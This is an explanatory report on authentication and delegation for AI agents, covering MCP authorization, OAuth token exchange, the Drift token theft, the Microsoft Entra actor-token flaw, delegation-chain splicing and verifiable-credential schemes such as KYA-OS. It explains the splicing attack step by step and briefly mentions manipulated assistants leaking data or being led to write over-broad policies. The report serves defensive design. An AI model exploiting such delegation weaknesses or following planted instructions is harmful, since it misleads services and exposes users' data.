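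The identity therefore belongs to the software and, as with Web Bot Auth, can stay the same when Company A changes the model. Otsuka and colleagues similarly argue that workload credentials in general show that a trusted process is running but do not guarantee what it will do next.

AIMS also places the translation of Alice's request into permissions outside its scope. The draft calls her request a mission and expects the agent to work out which permissions it needs, so the draft doesn't ensure that "at most 120 euros" becomes a limit in a token.

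### What tool servers use

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how much of this is used in practice. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data. A company that wants agents to use its service can run an MCP server, often called a tool server, which lists the available tools and carries out requests. The rail company could run one that lets agents search for trains and buy tickets.

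The first version of the Model Context Protocol did not require authentication for remote servers, and OAuth was added in March 2025. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the release of 28 July 2026, still makes authorization optional. A server that uses it rejects any request without a token and directs the agent's software to an authorization server. The software must state which tool server the token is for, and the tool server must reject tokens meant for others. The tool server also may not pass the token it receives on to another service. These rules block the simplest misuse of a token, but the software still sends it as a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use. The specification's list of underlying standards includes neither DPoP nor token exchange.

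Most of the July changes tighten existing rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists six refinements and says none is a new concept. For example, if a response names the authorization server it came from, the agent's software must now check that name. It must also keep credentials from different authorization servers separate.

Surveys of public tool servers suggest that many do not use OAuth at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live servers by sending opening messages. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, drew on eleven sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and tested 414 servers in July 2026. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, cites an earlier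 scan by Knostic.

| Survey | Date | Servers | Without OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knostic, cited by Prakash | 2025 | About 2,000 | All, with no authentication of any kind |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 69.55% (40.55% with no authentication, 29.00% with static tokens or API keys) |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% |

The samples are too different to show a trend. They also count all servers equally, whether a server is an abandoned weekend project or a service with a million users. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the servers without authentication and found mostly tests and demonstrations. Padilla found that 41.6% of the servers in one round had disappeared three days later. But some of the open servers matter. Zhou and colleagues found one that was an internal customer database, exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records including names,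 phone numbers and addresses.

OAuth does not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. They started with 2,428 OAuth servers, kept only those where any client can register itself automatically, and then dropped duplicates, failures and servers behind company access controls. The 119 are therefore probably more open than the rest. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of them. The July release deprecates automatic registration in favour of a public web address where each client describes itself, but keeps it for older servers.

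Companies that want to manage their employees' agents have more choice. Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, reports that MCP gained Enterprise-Managed Authorization on 18 June 2026. This feature lets an employer's identity provider grant access to approved tool servers, using a grant closely related to identity chaining. Otsuka and colleagues describe several commercial products, including HashiCorp's Vault, a store for passwords and keys that now accepts SPIFFE identities. They found that the products use incompatible credential formats and different rules for delegation, so a service that uses one product may not recognize an agent approved by another.

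### An absent user and a longer chain

OAuth's usual consent page assumes that Alice is at her browser and has one application to approve. An agent may work for hours after she has left and discover which permissions it needs only as it works. MCP's remedy is to request a new token with the earlier permissions plus the missing ones. Alice doesn't have to approve the same things twice, but the token gets broader as the task goes on.

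An authorization server can instead send a confirmation request to Alice's phone. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions and say that a click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. They concede that the current standard for such requests works poorly when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task. Otsuka and colleagues argue that the method cannot scale to the speed at which agents work. Phone confirmation seems reasonable for a 95-euro ticket, but not for hundreds of small requests an hour.

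Permission can also become outdated. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that systems must reassess authorization as a task develops. Suppose Alice tells the app to wait for a cheaper seat and then cancels her trip. If the app fails to pass this on, the booking assistant may use its still-valid token to buy the seat.

Longer chains are a separate and common difficulty. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 pass requests on to another service, such as GitHub, under a second OAuth arrangement. Token exchange can record earlier actors in a chain because it allows one `act` claim inside another. If the booking assistant used a seat-search service, the token could name that service as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. Prakash's objection that OAuth authenticates only the last step and keeps no record of the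 authorizations before it is therefore too strong as a description of token exchange.

The objection still has force, because Jones and colleagues tell services to treat earlier actors as information only and ignore them when deciding on access. Earlier actors do not sign their entries, so the history is only as reliable as the servers that wrote it, and an attacker may be able to splice together a false history. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across token types.

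Prakash proposes a token to which each agent adds a signed block that can narrow the permissions but never widen them. Each block takes 340 to 380 bytes, and in Prakash's tests the system rejected all 600 attacks. Prakash chose the six kinds of attack tested, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds. Every service would also need new software to read the tokens, whereas OAuth is already in place.

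The IETF's OAuth group has begun to reconsider whether its assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes a series of online meetings on this question in September 2026, with more planned for October. She cautions that the proposals are at different stages and that discussing a proposal does not mean accepting it. At the 14 September meeting, the group considered an alternative to DPoP in which software proves possession of its key with HTTP Message Signatures, the standard behind Web Bot Auth. Unlike a standard DPoP proof, those signatures can also protect the body of Alice's order.

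## False delegation records: a token theft, the Microsoft Entra flaw and chain splicing

A delegation token lets the rail company record that Company A's assistant bought a seat for Alice. That record can be false even if the token's signature is valid. In 2025 thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies, and a researcher found that he could use a Microsoft service to pose as nearly any user of nearly any organisation. In 2026 a post on the OAuth mailing list described how an honest server could sign a record of a delegation that never happened.

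### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, an online database for customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

In August 2025 Google's threat researchers reported that a group they call UNC6395 had stolen these tokens and used them to export data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The thieves took contact details and the text of support cases, and searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the copied text and replaced them.

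Salesloft, which owns Drift, found that an intruder had been in its GitHub account between March and June and had then reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were. This gave the thieves access that hundreds of other companies had granted.

Salesforce's software worked as designed, because the thieves presented valid bearer tokens. They needed no password or second login check, because somebody at each company had already approved the connection. Salesforce's records therefore attributed the thieves' activity to the Drift connection. To help victims separate the theft from Drift's normal traffic, Google published the thieves' IP addresses and the User-Agent lines of their tools, though a more careful thief could have copied Drift's User-Agent line.

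On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, which stopped the thieves but also disconnected every customer. Proof of possession might have limited the damage earlier, but only if Drift had kept its private keys somewhere safer than its tokens, since an intruder who found both could use both. If the keys had been in hardware that never releases them, the thieves would have had to work from inside Drift's systems, where Salesloft had a better chance of noticing them. Company A would face the same problem if it stored tokens for thousands of customers like Alice.

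### Actor tokens in Microsoft Entra ID

Microsoft Entra ID signs employees in to Microsoft's cloud and to many other products. Each customer organisation has a separate area, called a tenant, and an administrator of one tenant should have no power in another.

In July 2025 the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way across that boundary. When one Microsoft service acted for a user at another, it used an undocumented token called an actor token, which was Microsoft's own format and not the actor token in OAuth token exchange. The part of the message that named the user was unsigned, and an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's data did not check which tenant the actor token came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could have acted as any user in almost any other tenant, including its most powerful administrators. He thought the only exceptions were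 probably the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments.

The victims would have had little evidence, because neither requesting such a token nor reading data through the old interface left an entry in their logs. Changing data did leave an entry, but it combined the impersonated administrator's account name with the name of a Microsoft service.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft stopped applications from obtaining these tokens for the old interface, and on 4 September it issued the flaw's public identifier, CVE-2025-55241. Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had exploited the flaw, but customers cannot check this because their own logs would not have recorded an intruder reading their data.

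Microsoft runs the service, so one fix protected every customer. A weakness in a public standard is harder to repair because many companies write their own software for it.

### Two genuine tokens and a false record

In late February 2026 a participant on the OAuth mailing list posted *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, which describes such a weakness. In its example, Alice gives a task to Agent-X, which passes part of it to Agent-Y. Separately, Bob gives a task to Agent-M, which passes part of it to Agent-N. An attacker controls Agent-X, which holds a token for Alice from her task. Agent-X also obtains a credential that identifies Agent-N, either by copying it from a shared system or with Agent-N's cooperation.

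Agent-X then asks the authorization server to exchange the two. The server finds a valid signature on each and issues a new token:

| Token | User | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's task | Alice | Agent-Y | Agent-X |
| Bob's task | Bob | Agent-N | Agent-M |
| Spliced | Alice | Agent-N | Agent-X |

Agent-N had permission to work only for Bob, but the signature on the spliced token is genuine, so the service that receives it has no reason to refuse it. The server checked the two inputs separately, and the token exchange standard does not require it to check that they belong to the same task.

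In the write-up's hospital example, a radiology agent that writes reports from scans might appear to act for a cancer specialist and gain access to records it should never see. In another, a routine software release appears to have delegated work to an agent meant for emergencies, bypassing the approvals that an emergency requires.

Its author rates the weakness as critical for systems that use the delegation chain for access decisions or audits, and thinks many such systems are vulnerable. The evidence for that is thin. The author worked from the text of the standard with the AI models Claude and Gemini, and describes no test against a running server. The attack requires a compromised agent that takes part in several chains and a server that makes no further checks. Those checks are optional under the standard, and nobody has published a count of how many servers make them.

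The write-up cites CVE-2025-55241 as a precedent, but the flaw only partly supports the argument. It shows how much harm can follow if a service accepts an actor token from the wrong context. However, Microsoft's service left out a check that its own design depended on, whereas a server that issues a spliced token may be following the standard correctly.

### Are earlier actors only informational?

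The author expected specification writers to reply that this is a fault in implementations, because the standard calls earlier actors "informational only" for access decisions. The author answers that companies will use any identity data they log. Auditors rely on it to assign blame, and software increasingly uses it to check whether a human was involved or how many agents a request passed through.

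In the spliced token, the earlier actor, Agent-X, did handle Alice's task, but the entry for the current actor, Agent-N, is false. Under the standard, services should take the current actor into account. If a service trusts Agent-N more than Agent-X, the attacker gains access as well as a record that falsely names Agent-N.

However, if Agent-N lent its credential willingly, calling the delegation fictitious is too strong, because Agent-N did agree to act on Alice's task, although neither Alice nor the server's operator approved that. The record is plainly false only if Agent-X used a stolen credential.

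Another likely objection is that OAuth assumes a trustworthy server. The author replies that the server in the example is trustworthy but receives mismatched inputs. If a chain crosses several companies, no single server has access to all of it.

### What would each proposal sign?

The simplest repair uses the `may_act` claim from token exchange. If Alice's token named only Agent-Y in that claim, the issuing server's signature would cover the restriction, and a server that enforced it would refuse Agent-N. But the claim is optional, and it can't help if the stolen credential belongs to Agent-Y. The write-up also suggests that companies keep their own register of delegations and compare incoming chains with it.

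One participant, who was working on a related draft, replied to the post and agreed that the gap was structural, but doubted that a token could list every permitted actor in advance. An agent often discovers which helpers it needs only as it works, and a complete list could make tokens very large. The participant suggested that the agent instead ask the server for a new token each time it needs a particular helper. The server could check its policy or notify the user, then address the token to that helper alone. These were one participant's views, not a decision of the OAuth group.

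Other proposals add signatures to the history. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) has each server that adds an actor to a token also sign a receipt recording the user, the new actor, the server and the time. The receipt can also include the token's identifier and the key to which the server bound the token. Each new receipt contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can change an older receipt without breaking the link. A rail company at the end of the chain could check each step against the key of the server that recorded it, instead of relying on the last server to have copied the history faithfully.

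Receipts protect a record after a server has made it. They would not prevent the Alice and Bob splice, because the server that accepted Agent-N's credential would also sign a receipt naming Agent-N. McGuinness also warns that companies may use different names for the same user, so the names on older receipts may differ from the one on the current token. A receipt from an unrelated user's chain could then appear to belong to the current user's chain if it names the same agent. He tells services not to base access decisions on receipts with differing names unless they can confirm that the names refer to the same person.

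*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a `delegation_chain` claim with one record for each delegation step. Each record names the agent that delegated the task and the agent that received it, and can include a policy that software can enforce. In the draft's example, the policy allows only an inventory check on item 123. A 120-euro limit on Alice's ticket could be written the same way.

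The authorization server signs each record, and the delegating agent may sign it too. Each step has to keep the same permissions or narrow them. This would help because, as the IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes, such a limit often depends on the issuer's own policy, and outsiders cannot verify it from the token. The server can also pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it, for example when the receiving agent is new or the operation is risky.

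Requiring Agent-X to sign under this scheme would not prevent the splice, because Agent-X could still sign a statement that it delegated Alice's task to Agent-N, and Agent-N signs nothing in that record. But the signature would be useful evidence against Agent-X in a dispute. A company that omits the optional agent signature relies on the server alone.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to preventing the splice. In its scheme, an agent joins the chain only when it acts towards the next service, and under the stronger "verified" versions it must sign a proof of that step. Agent-X could not make this proof with a copied credential without Agent-N's private key. Agent-N could still cooperate, but its signature would then show that it took part. A service can also sign an acknowledgment that it accepted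 responsibility for a request it received.

These protections require a lot of work. Agents must manage signing keys, and participants must keep the proofs for later audits. The draft runs to more than a hundred pages, and every company in a chain must support the same version of the scheme. The drafts by McGuinness, Liu and colleagues, and Prasad and colleagues are individual proposals, not OAuth group documents.

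### How much of the chain to reveal

A complete history helps an auditor but reveals to every service along the way who else was involved. The write-up's author expected some people to defend unsigned histories because they let a server drop a step to protect somebody's privacy. The author objects that nobody can then tell a legitimate omission from a splice, and would replace a hidden step with a signed statement that something was left out.

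Prasad and colleagues offer three levels of disclosure. Suppose that Company A's app passes Alice's request to the booking assistant, which uses a seat-search service to contact the rail company:

| Level | What the rail company sees | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The app, the assistant and the search service | An emergency change to critical infrastructure |
| Subset | Only the actors that the authorization server chooses to show, or none | A confidential review of a company merger |
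| Actor-only | The search service | Processing of a bank's wire payments |

Disclosing less also limits what a service can decide. At the actor-only level, the rail company can't enforce a rule that requests must begin in an app it has approved. Prasad and colleagues partly make up for this in the verified versions, whose tokens also contain a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds the token to the signed proofs. An auditor who later obtains the proofs can check them against the commitment.

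Hiding names does not remove all links between requests. All the tokens in a chain share one identifier, so two services that compared their logs could tell that they had worked on the same task, even if neither saw the whole chain. Keys can also link requests, and McGuinness advises servers to leave key details out of receipts unless they have assessed what the recipients could learn.

### The AUDIT proposal

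A signed chain can show who passed authority to whom, but settling a dispute may also require knowing what the user asked for and what each agent did. An IETF proposal called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) would link records of all three.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example close to Alice's. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

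In Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, the user's software records requests and approvals, the agents record their actions and delegations, and the services record what they did. A shared identifier travels with the requests so that an auditor can fit the records together. Kühlewind and Birkholz normally want the records kept in a store separate from the agent, since an agent's own records cannot by themselves settle a dispute with an outsider. Each party can also add signed evidence about where a record came from, or register it in an independent log.

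This might expose a splice that no single server could detect. If Agent-X had used a stolen credential, Agent-N's records would show no work for Alice. Someone would need access to both sets of records to notice. The architecture is also meant to reconstruct events afterwards, not to stop them.

It could also reveal far more about Alice than a token does. Flanagan contrasts knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing the instructions they gave an agent. Those instructions might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that their employer should not know about. No company in the transaction needs all of this, but an identifier they all share would make it easier to piece together.

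The proposal has had a slow start. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a Birds of a Feather session, where the IETF explores whether to start new work, in May 2026. She aimed to form a working group, and listed six existing groups with overlapping technology, including those responsible for OAuth, workload identity and Web Bot Auth. Thomas Fossati also raised concerns about overlap that month, in a message quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The request's history does not include a reason, so the overlap may have played a part, but that is only a guess.

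The session went ahead at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allotted it 90 minutes, including 30 for open discussion of its scope and charter, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. No decision to form a working group was evident by early December 2026. The architecture is still an individual draft, and its current version expires in March 2027.

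## Verifiable credentials: a signed delegation that any service can check

With token exchange, the rail company learns from an authorization server what Alice allowed, and has to trust that server. With a verifiable credential, an issuer signs a set of claims and gives them to a holder, who can show them to any verifier that trusts the issuer. If Alice signed a credential that let Company A's assistant spend 120 euros on a train ticket, the assistant could show it to a railway that had never dealt with either of them.

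### How a credential works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, published the current model in May 2025. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, compare these credentials to driving licences and university degrees. Suppose that Alice's city gives her a residence credential and that the rail company sells cheaper tickets to the city's adult residents. Without the signature and some technical fields, the credential might look like this:

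```json
{
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "ResidentCredential"],
  "issuer": "https://registry.city.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-01-10T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2028-01-10T00:00:00Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "name": "Alice Example",
    "address": "4 Mill Lane",
    "resident": true,
    "ageOver": 18
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
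    "statusListIndex": "94567",
    "statusListCredential": "https://registry.city.example/status/3"
  }
}
```

Alice would get the credential and use it as follows:

1. The city, as issuer, checks Alice's papers, writes the claims and signs them. This signature is the proof. The city can also include a public key from Alice's wallet, the app that stores her credentials.
2. Alice, as holder, keeps the credential in the wallet.
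3. The rail company, as verifier, asks for evidence of residence and sends a one-time challenge.
4. The wallet answers with a presentation, which contains the claims and a signature over the challenge. Nobody can reuse the presentation later, because the next challenge will be different.
5. The rail company checks both signatures and the dates. It also looks up entry 94567 in the city's status list, where the city marks the credentials it has cancelled.
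6. The rail company decides whether it accepts this city's word on residence and whether the claims meet its fare rules.

Sporny and colleagues call the fifth step verification and the sixth validation. They warn that verification does not show that the claims are true. If a clerk entered the wrong address, the credential would still pass verification. They leave validation to each verifier.

The city takes no part in the sale. With an ordinary "sign in with" service, one company both vouches for the user and handles each sign-in, so it knows which sites the user signs in to. The W3C model splits those jobs between the issuer and the holder. The holder doesn't have to be the person the claims describe. A parent can hold a child's credential, and an assistant could hold one about Alice.

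### Proving residence without a name

The cheaper fare depends on two claims in the credential, `resident` and `ageOver`. Alice would rather not share her name and address, but deleting them from the credential would invalidate the city's signature.

One of the formats that W3C recommends avoids this by using fingerprints. The city adds random text to each claim, computes a fingerprint of the result, and signs the list of fingerprints instead of the claims themselves. Alice receives the signed list, the claims and the random texts. To get the fare, her wallet sends the list with the two claims she wants to show and their random texts. The rail company computes those two fingerprints and finds them in the list. It sees only fingerprints for her name and address. Without the random text, the company could find her address by computing the fingerprint of every address in the city until one matched.

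The city also helped by including `ageOver` instead of a birth date. Sporny and colleagues encourage issuers to use such abstract claims, because a birth date and a postal code together can be enough to identify someone.

Withholding her name does not make Alice anonymous. The fingerprints and the city's signature are the same each time she shows the credential, so the rail company could link her purchases, and a hotel that saw the same credential could match its records with the rail company's. Some newer signature schemes avoid this by letting the wallet make a fresh proof each time. Even then, "adult resident" might describe only a few hundred people in a village. If Alice pays by card from her own account, the rail company knows who she is anyway, so selective disclosure would help her more while the assistant is still comparing fares.

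It also protects her only from the verifier. If Company A's assistant holds the whole credential, Company A can read her address, and a manipulated assistant might disclose it to a website. It would be safer to keep the wallet on Alice's phone and have it give the assistant a presentation containing only the two claims.

### South and colleagues' three tokens

A residence credential describes Alice but does not let anyone act for her. A January 2025 proposal by South and colleagues adds permission to do so. It builds on *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) by Chan and colleagues, which proposed that AI systems carry identifiers with information about the system.

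According to South and colleagues, the earlier proposal by Chan and colleagues considered three threats: an attacker might change an ID in transit, forge one in the name of a well-known company, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. To counter these, Chan and colleagues proposed a signature over both the ID and the agent's output, but any later change to the output, even a harmless correction, invalidates the signature.

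South and colleagues add the person and the permission. They start from OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use for sign-in. Alice signs in with an OpenID provider, an identity provider such as Google. She registers the assistant with the provider, or Company A does so for her in the background. She then signs a delegation. The result is three tokens:

| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
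|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The OpenID provider | Information about Alice, as in an ordinary sign-in |
| Agent-ID token | The OpenID provider, after registration | An identifier for the assistant, and optionally its documentation, capabilities, limitations and relations to other AI systems |
| Delegation token | Alice, with her own signature | References to the other two tokens, what the assistant may do, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation; optionally a summary of the task and an address for logs |

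The references tie the three tokens together, and they can be fingerprints. If someone replaced the assistant's token with another agent's, the fingerprint in Alice's delegation would no longer match.

South and colleagues illustrate the agent's properties with a doctor who uses an agent on a medical portal. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as the doctor and gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's token had listed its limitations, the portal could have asked a person to watch the video. But the token would be only as accurate as the information somebody entered at registration. Even if it named a model from laboratory M, it would not prove which model produced the diagnosis.

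Alice's own signature is the main advance over token exchange, because the rail company could show it to her bank if she denied agreeing to the purchase.

South and colleagues also see a legal benefit. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by a representative's acts if an outsider reasonably believed that the representative had permission. A signed delegation lets the outsider check that permission. They also cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. A rail company that agreed to check delegations but didn't might therefore have a weaker claim against Alice. South and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how courts will apply the older doctrines to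 AI agents.

Their design weakens Alice's privacy, because the OpenID provider can see which services her agents use. It can also require a separate sign-in for each service. W3C credentials avoid both problems, but the software for renewing and cancelling permissions is less mature. South and colleagues favour a combination in which credentials carry the details and OpenID tokens get the agent through existing sign-in systems, but they leave the conversion between the two for future work.

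### Turning a sentence into a rule

Alice would like to write "Buy me one train ticket for at most 120 euros." Ordinary software cannot enforce a sentence, and a language model may misread it or fall for planted instructions. South and colleagues therefore use the model to write the rule and ordinary software to enforce it:

1. The user writes the permission in plain language. In their example, an agent may read and write the directories for "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders.
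2. A language model translates this into a structured policy, which lists the permitted directories and denies access to one called "financials2023".
3. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary, and approves it.

Alice's policy could name the rail company's website, one purchase, a maximum of 120 euros and a deadline of this evening. South and colleagues describe a similar credential for a web-browsing agent, listing approved sites, permitted actions and spending limits. Each website would check the credential and block any request the credential doesn't allow.

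They recommend basing such rules on resources, such as files, websites and accounts, because a system can list them. A task like "draft a financial report" is much harder to define. Resource limits also remain in force if an attacker deceives the model. The assistant might then choose the wrong train, but it couldn't open Alice's bank account unless the policy included that account.

Translation is the weak step. People use vague terms like "sensitive data", and users may miss subtle errors, especially in a long policy. An attacker might also manipulate the model into writing a broader policy than the user intended. If the system asks for approval too often, users stop reading what they approve. South and colleagues did not measure how often models translate permissions correctly or how often users catch mistakes, so their method is plausible but untested.

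The service must also be able to interpret each rule it receives, and OAuth's scope labels have the same problem. South and colleagues list standard definitions for common agent tasks as future work.

A spending limit can also fail, because the assistant could show the same 120-euro credential to the rail company and a coach company at once. Each would see a purchase within the limit, and Alice could pay up to 240 euros. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes how simultaneous payments can exceed a limit in this way. It proposes reserving the money first and then issuing a single-use credential for one exact transaction. That would work, but some service has to keep track of the reservations, so the coach company could no longer rely on the credential alone. Signed mandates for agent payments also record what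 a buyer allowed.

### KYA-OS

The most developed system of this kind is KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System. Vouched, an identity verification company, began work on it in spring 2025 under the name MCP-I. In March 2026 Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group that develops open identity specifications. According to DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), the name changed in April because the system is meant for more than the Model Context Protocol. Version 1.0.0 of the specification followed in the summer.

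*Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* (Keisner and Hobbs) compares a KYA-OS delegation to a power of attorney. A title company can accept a notarised document from a lawyer it has never met, because the document names the client and sets out what the lawyer may do. Similarly, an agent using KYA-OS presents its own identity, a credential for the user's identity, and a delegation credential.

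An agent identifies itself with a decentralized identifier (DID), which a service can use to find the agent's public key. Some DIDs are derived from the key itself, and others are tied to a web domain. According to Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs*, the agent's rights come only from the delegation, not from its DID. The delegation specifies an expiry time, exact permissions such as `payment:create`, and sometimes usage limits or permitted hours. For each request, the agent also shows that it holds its own key by signing a proof that refers to the delegation and typically expires after five minutes.

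Services can adopt KYA-OS at three levels. At the lowest level, they may keep using existing identifiers such as OpenID Connect. The requirement to verify DIDs and check delegation credentials when a request arrives starts at the second level. If a company announced that it supported KYA-OS, Alice would still need to know which level it had adopted.

Vouched's own product also does less than the specification describes. Under the specification, an agent can pass some of its permissions to a helper, and a user who cancels one delegation in the chain also cancels every delegation after it. Vouched currently checks only the last delegation and tells customers not to rely on cancellation spreading through the chain. So if Alice cancelled the assistant's permission, Vouched's check might still accept the seat-search service that the assistant had delegated to.

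The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the KYA-OS group was still moving its infrastructure to the foundation and was planning version 1.2 for later in the year. A separate group there was comparing several languages for delegated authority, so the foundation may not settle on KYA-OS.

There is little evidence from actual use. South and colleagues describe four possible uses of their design but report no trial. Keisner and Hobbs report that an online merchant used KYA-OS-style tools to let agents complete purchases, but they do not say how many purchases the agents made or how many the system wrongly refused. Vouched also prepared a demonstration of revocation for the DEF CON security conference. The only figure in the release announcement from Vouched and the foundation is nearly 10,000 unique visitors to the protocol's resources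 in four months, which indicates interest but not use.

### Organisations and government wallets

If Alice travels for work, the principal may be her employer. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies companies in financial transactions. It also runs a digital version, the vLEI, and approves the issuers, who check each company. The company can then have credentials issued to people who act for it in particular roles. A rail company could use these credentials to confirm that the employer exists and that the manager who signed the assistant's delegation holds the position she claims. The vLEI has its own credential format, so a service that reads only W3C credentials would need extra software.

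Government wallets could supply the proof about Alice herself. The European Union's 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. The regulation does not mention AI agents, and its definition of a user covers people and organisations but not software. It also requires that people share their data under their "sole control". Alice could approve a presentation on her phone and let the assistant deliver it. It is much less clear whether the assistant could open the wallet and choose the claims while she slept.

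### Who checks the issuers?

Keisner and Hobbs write that a service can verify an agent "without any advance coordination". This is true of the agent, but the rail company still has to decide beforehand whose signatures it accepts. Anyone can create a key, call themselves the City of Springfield and sign a flawless residence credential. A different party answers for each part of the evidence:

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What could be wrong despite a valid signature |
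|---|---|---|
| Alice's residence | Her city | An outdated or mistaken record |
| Alice's identity | An OpenID provider or identity-checking company | An account opened with a stolen passport |
| The employer's identity | An issuer that GLEIF approved | A company taken over by fraudsters after the check |
| The assistant's abilities | Whoever registered it | An exaggerated or outdated description |
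| The delegation | Alice | A signature made by someone else with her key |

A verifier that trusts GLEIF can follow a chain of signatures from GLEIF down to a company. Governments can publish lists of the issuers they approve. Nothing comparable exists for consumers' agents across countries and industries, so a small railway would probably accept credentials from a few large identity companies and refuse the rest. Those companies would then control people's access much as Cloudflare controls access for bots.

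In Vouched's system, people review the permissions an agent requests and grant them on a consent page that the system hosts. If the host also signs the delegation for Alice, the rail company again has to trust a server's statement about her. The delegation would carry her own signature only if she signed it with a key she controls.

### Lending a key

A challenge stops a thief who has copied an old presentation, but it does not stop a holder from sharing her credential. Alice could let a friend from another city use her wallet, and the rail company would still receive a correct answer. A wallet can make this harder by keeping the key in the phone's hardware, so that Alice would have to lend her phone too. The *DIF Newsletter #64* reports that a working group is developing this kind of device binding for one of the privacy-protecting signature schemes.

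People may lend their keys to agents for convenience. If Alice copied her wallet key to the assistant, the rail company could not tell the two apart, which is the same problem as sharing a password, despite the better cryptography. The proposals by South and colleagues and by the KYA-OS group avoid this by giving the assistant its own identity.

Company A could still share the assistant's key or lose it. Another agent could then use the assistant's genuine ID, which is the third threat in Chan and colleagues' list, and a signature cannot prevent that.

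For this reason the KYA-OS specification requires each agent to generate its own key and forbids anyone else to hold it. Vouched acknowledges that the agents it hosts for customers do not meet this requirement. Vouched creates their private keys on its own servers or receives them from a registration service, stores them encrypted, and passes them to the agents. An intruder who obtained these keys could sign as any of the hosted agents, just as the thieves who broke into Drift could use hundreds of companies' tokens.

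### Revoking a credential without tracking its holder

The simplest way to check whether a credential is still valid is to ask the issuer, but the issuer would then learn where Alice used it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) gives the example of a driving licence shown at the door of a bar. The W3C model forbids status checks that let an issuer track people this way.

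Their alternative is one long list that covers many people's credentials. Each credential has a position in the list, and the issuer cancels it by changing the value there from 0 to 1. The list has at least 131,072 positions. At that size it takes up 16 kilobytes, or a few hundred bytes after compression if the issuer has cancelled only a handful of credentials. The rail company downloads the whole list and looks up position 94567 itself, so the city learns at most that someone wanted the status of a credential on the list.

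The rail company can also store the list for later checks or fetch it through an intermediary. Alice's wallet can also supply a signed copy, so the rail company doesn't have to contact the city. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Hardman pointed out that verifiers can fetch lists before anyone presents a credential. If every US state issued digital driving licences, a police department would need lists from only 50 issuers.

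This protects Alice only if the city and the rail company behave well. Longley and colleagues admit that a malicious issuer could give each person a separate list, or that a verifier could tell the issuer whom it had seen. If Alice shows the same position number to the rail company and a hotel, they can use it to link her visits even though she withheld her name. The rail company could also keep checking that position after the sale. Longley and colleagues suggest that issuers let holders hide the status entry where a service does not need it, and replace credentials regularly, for example every three months.

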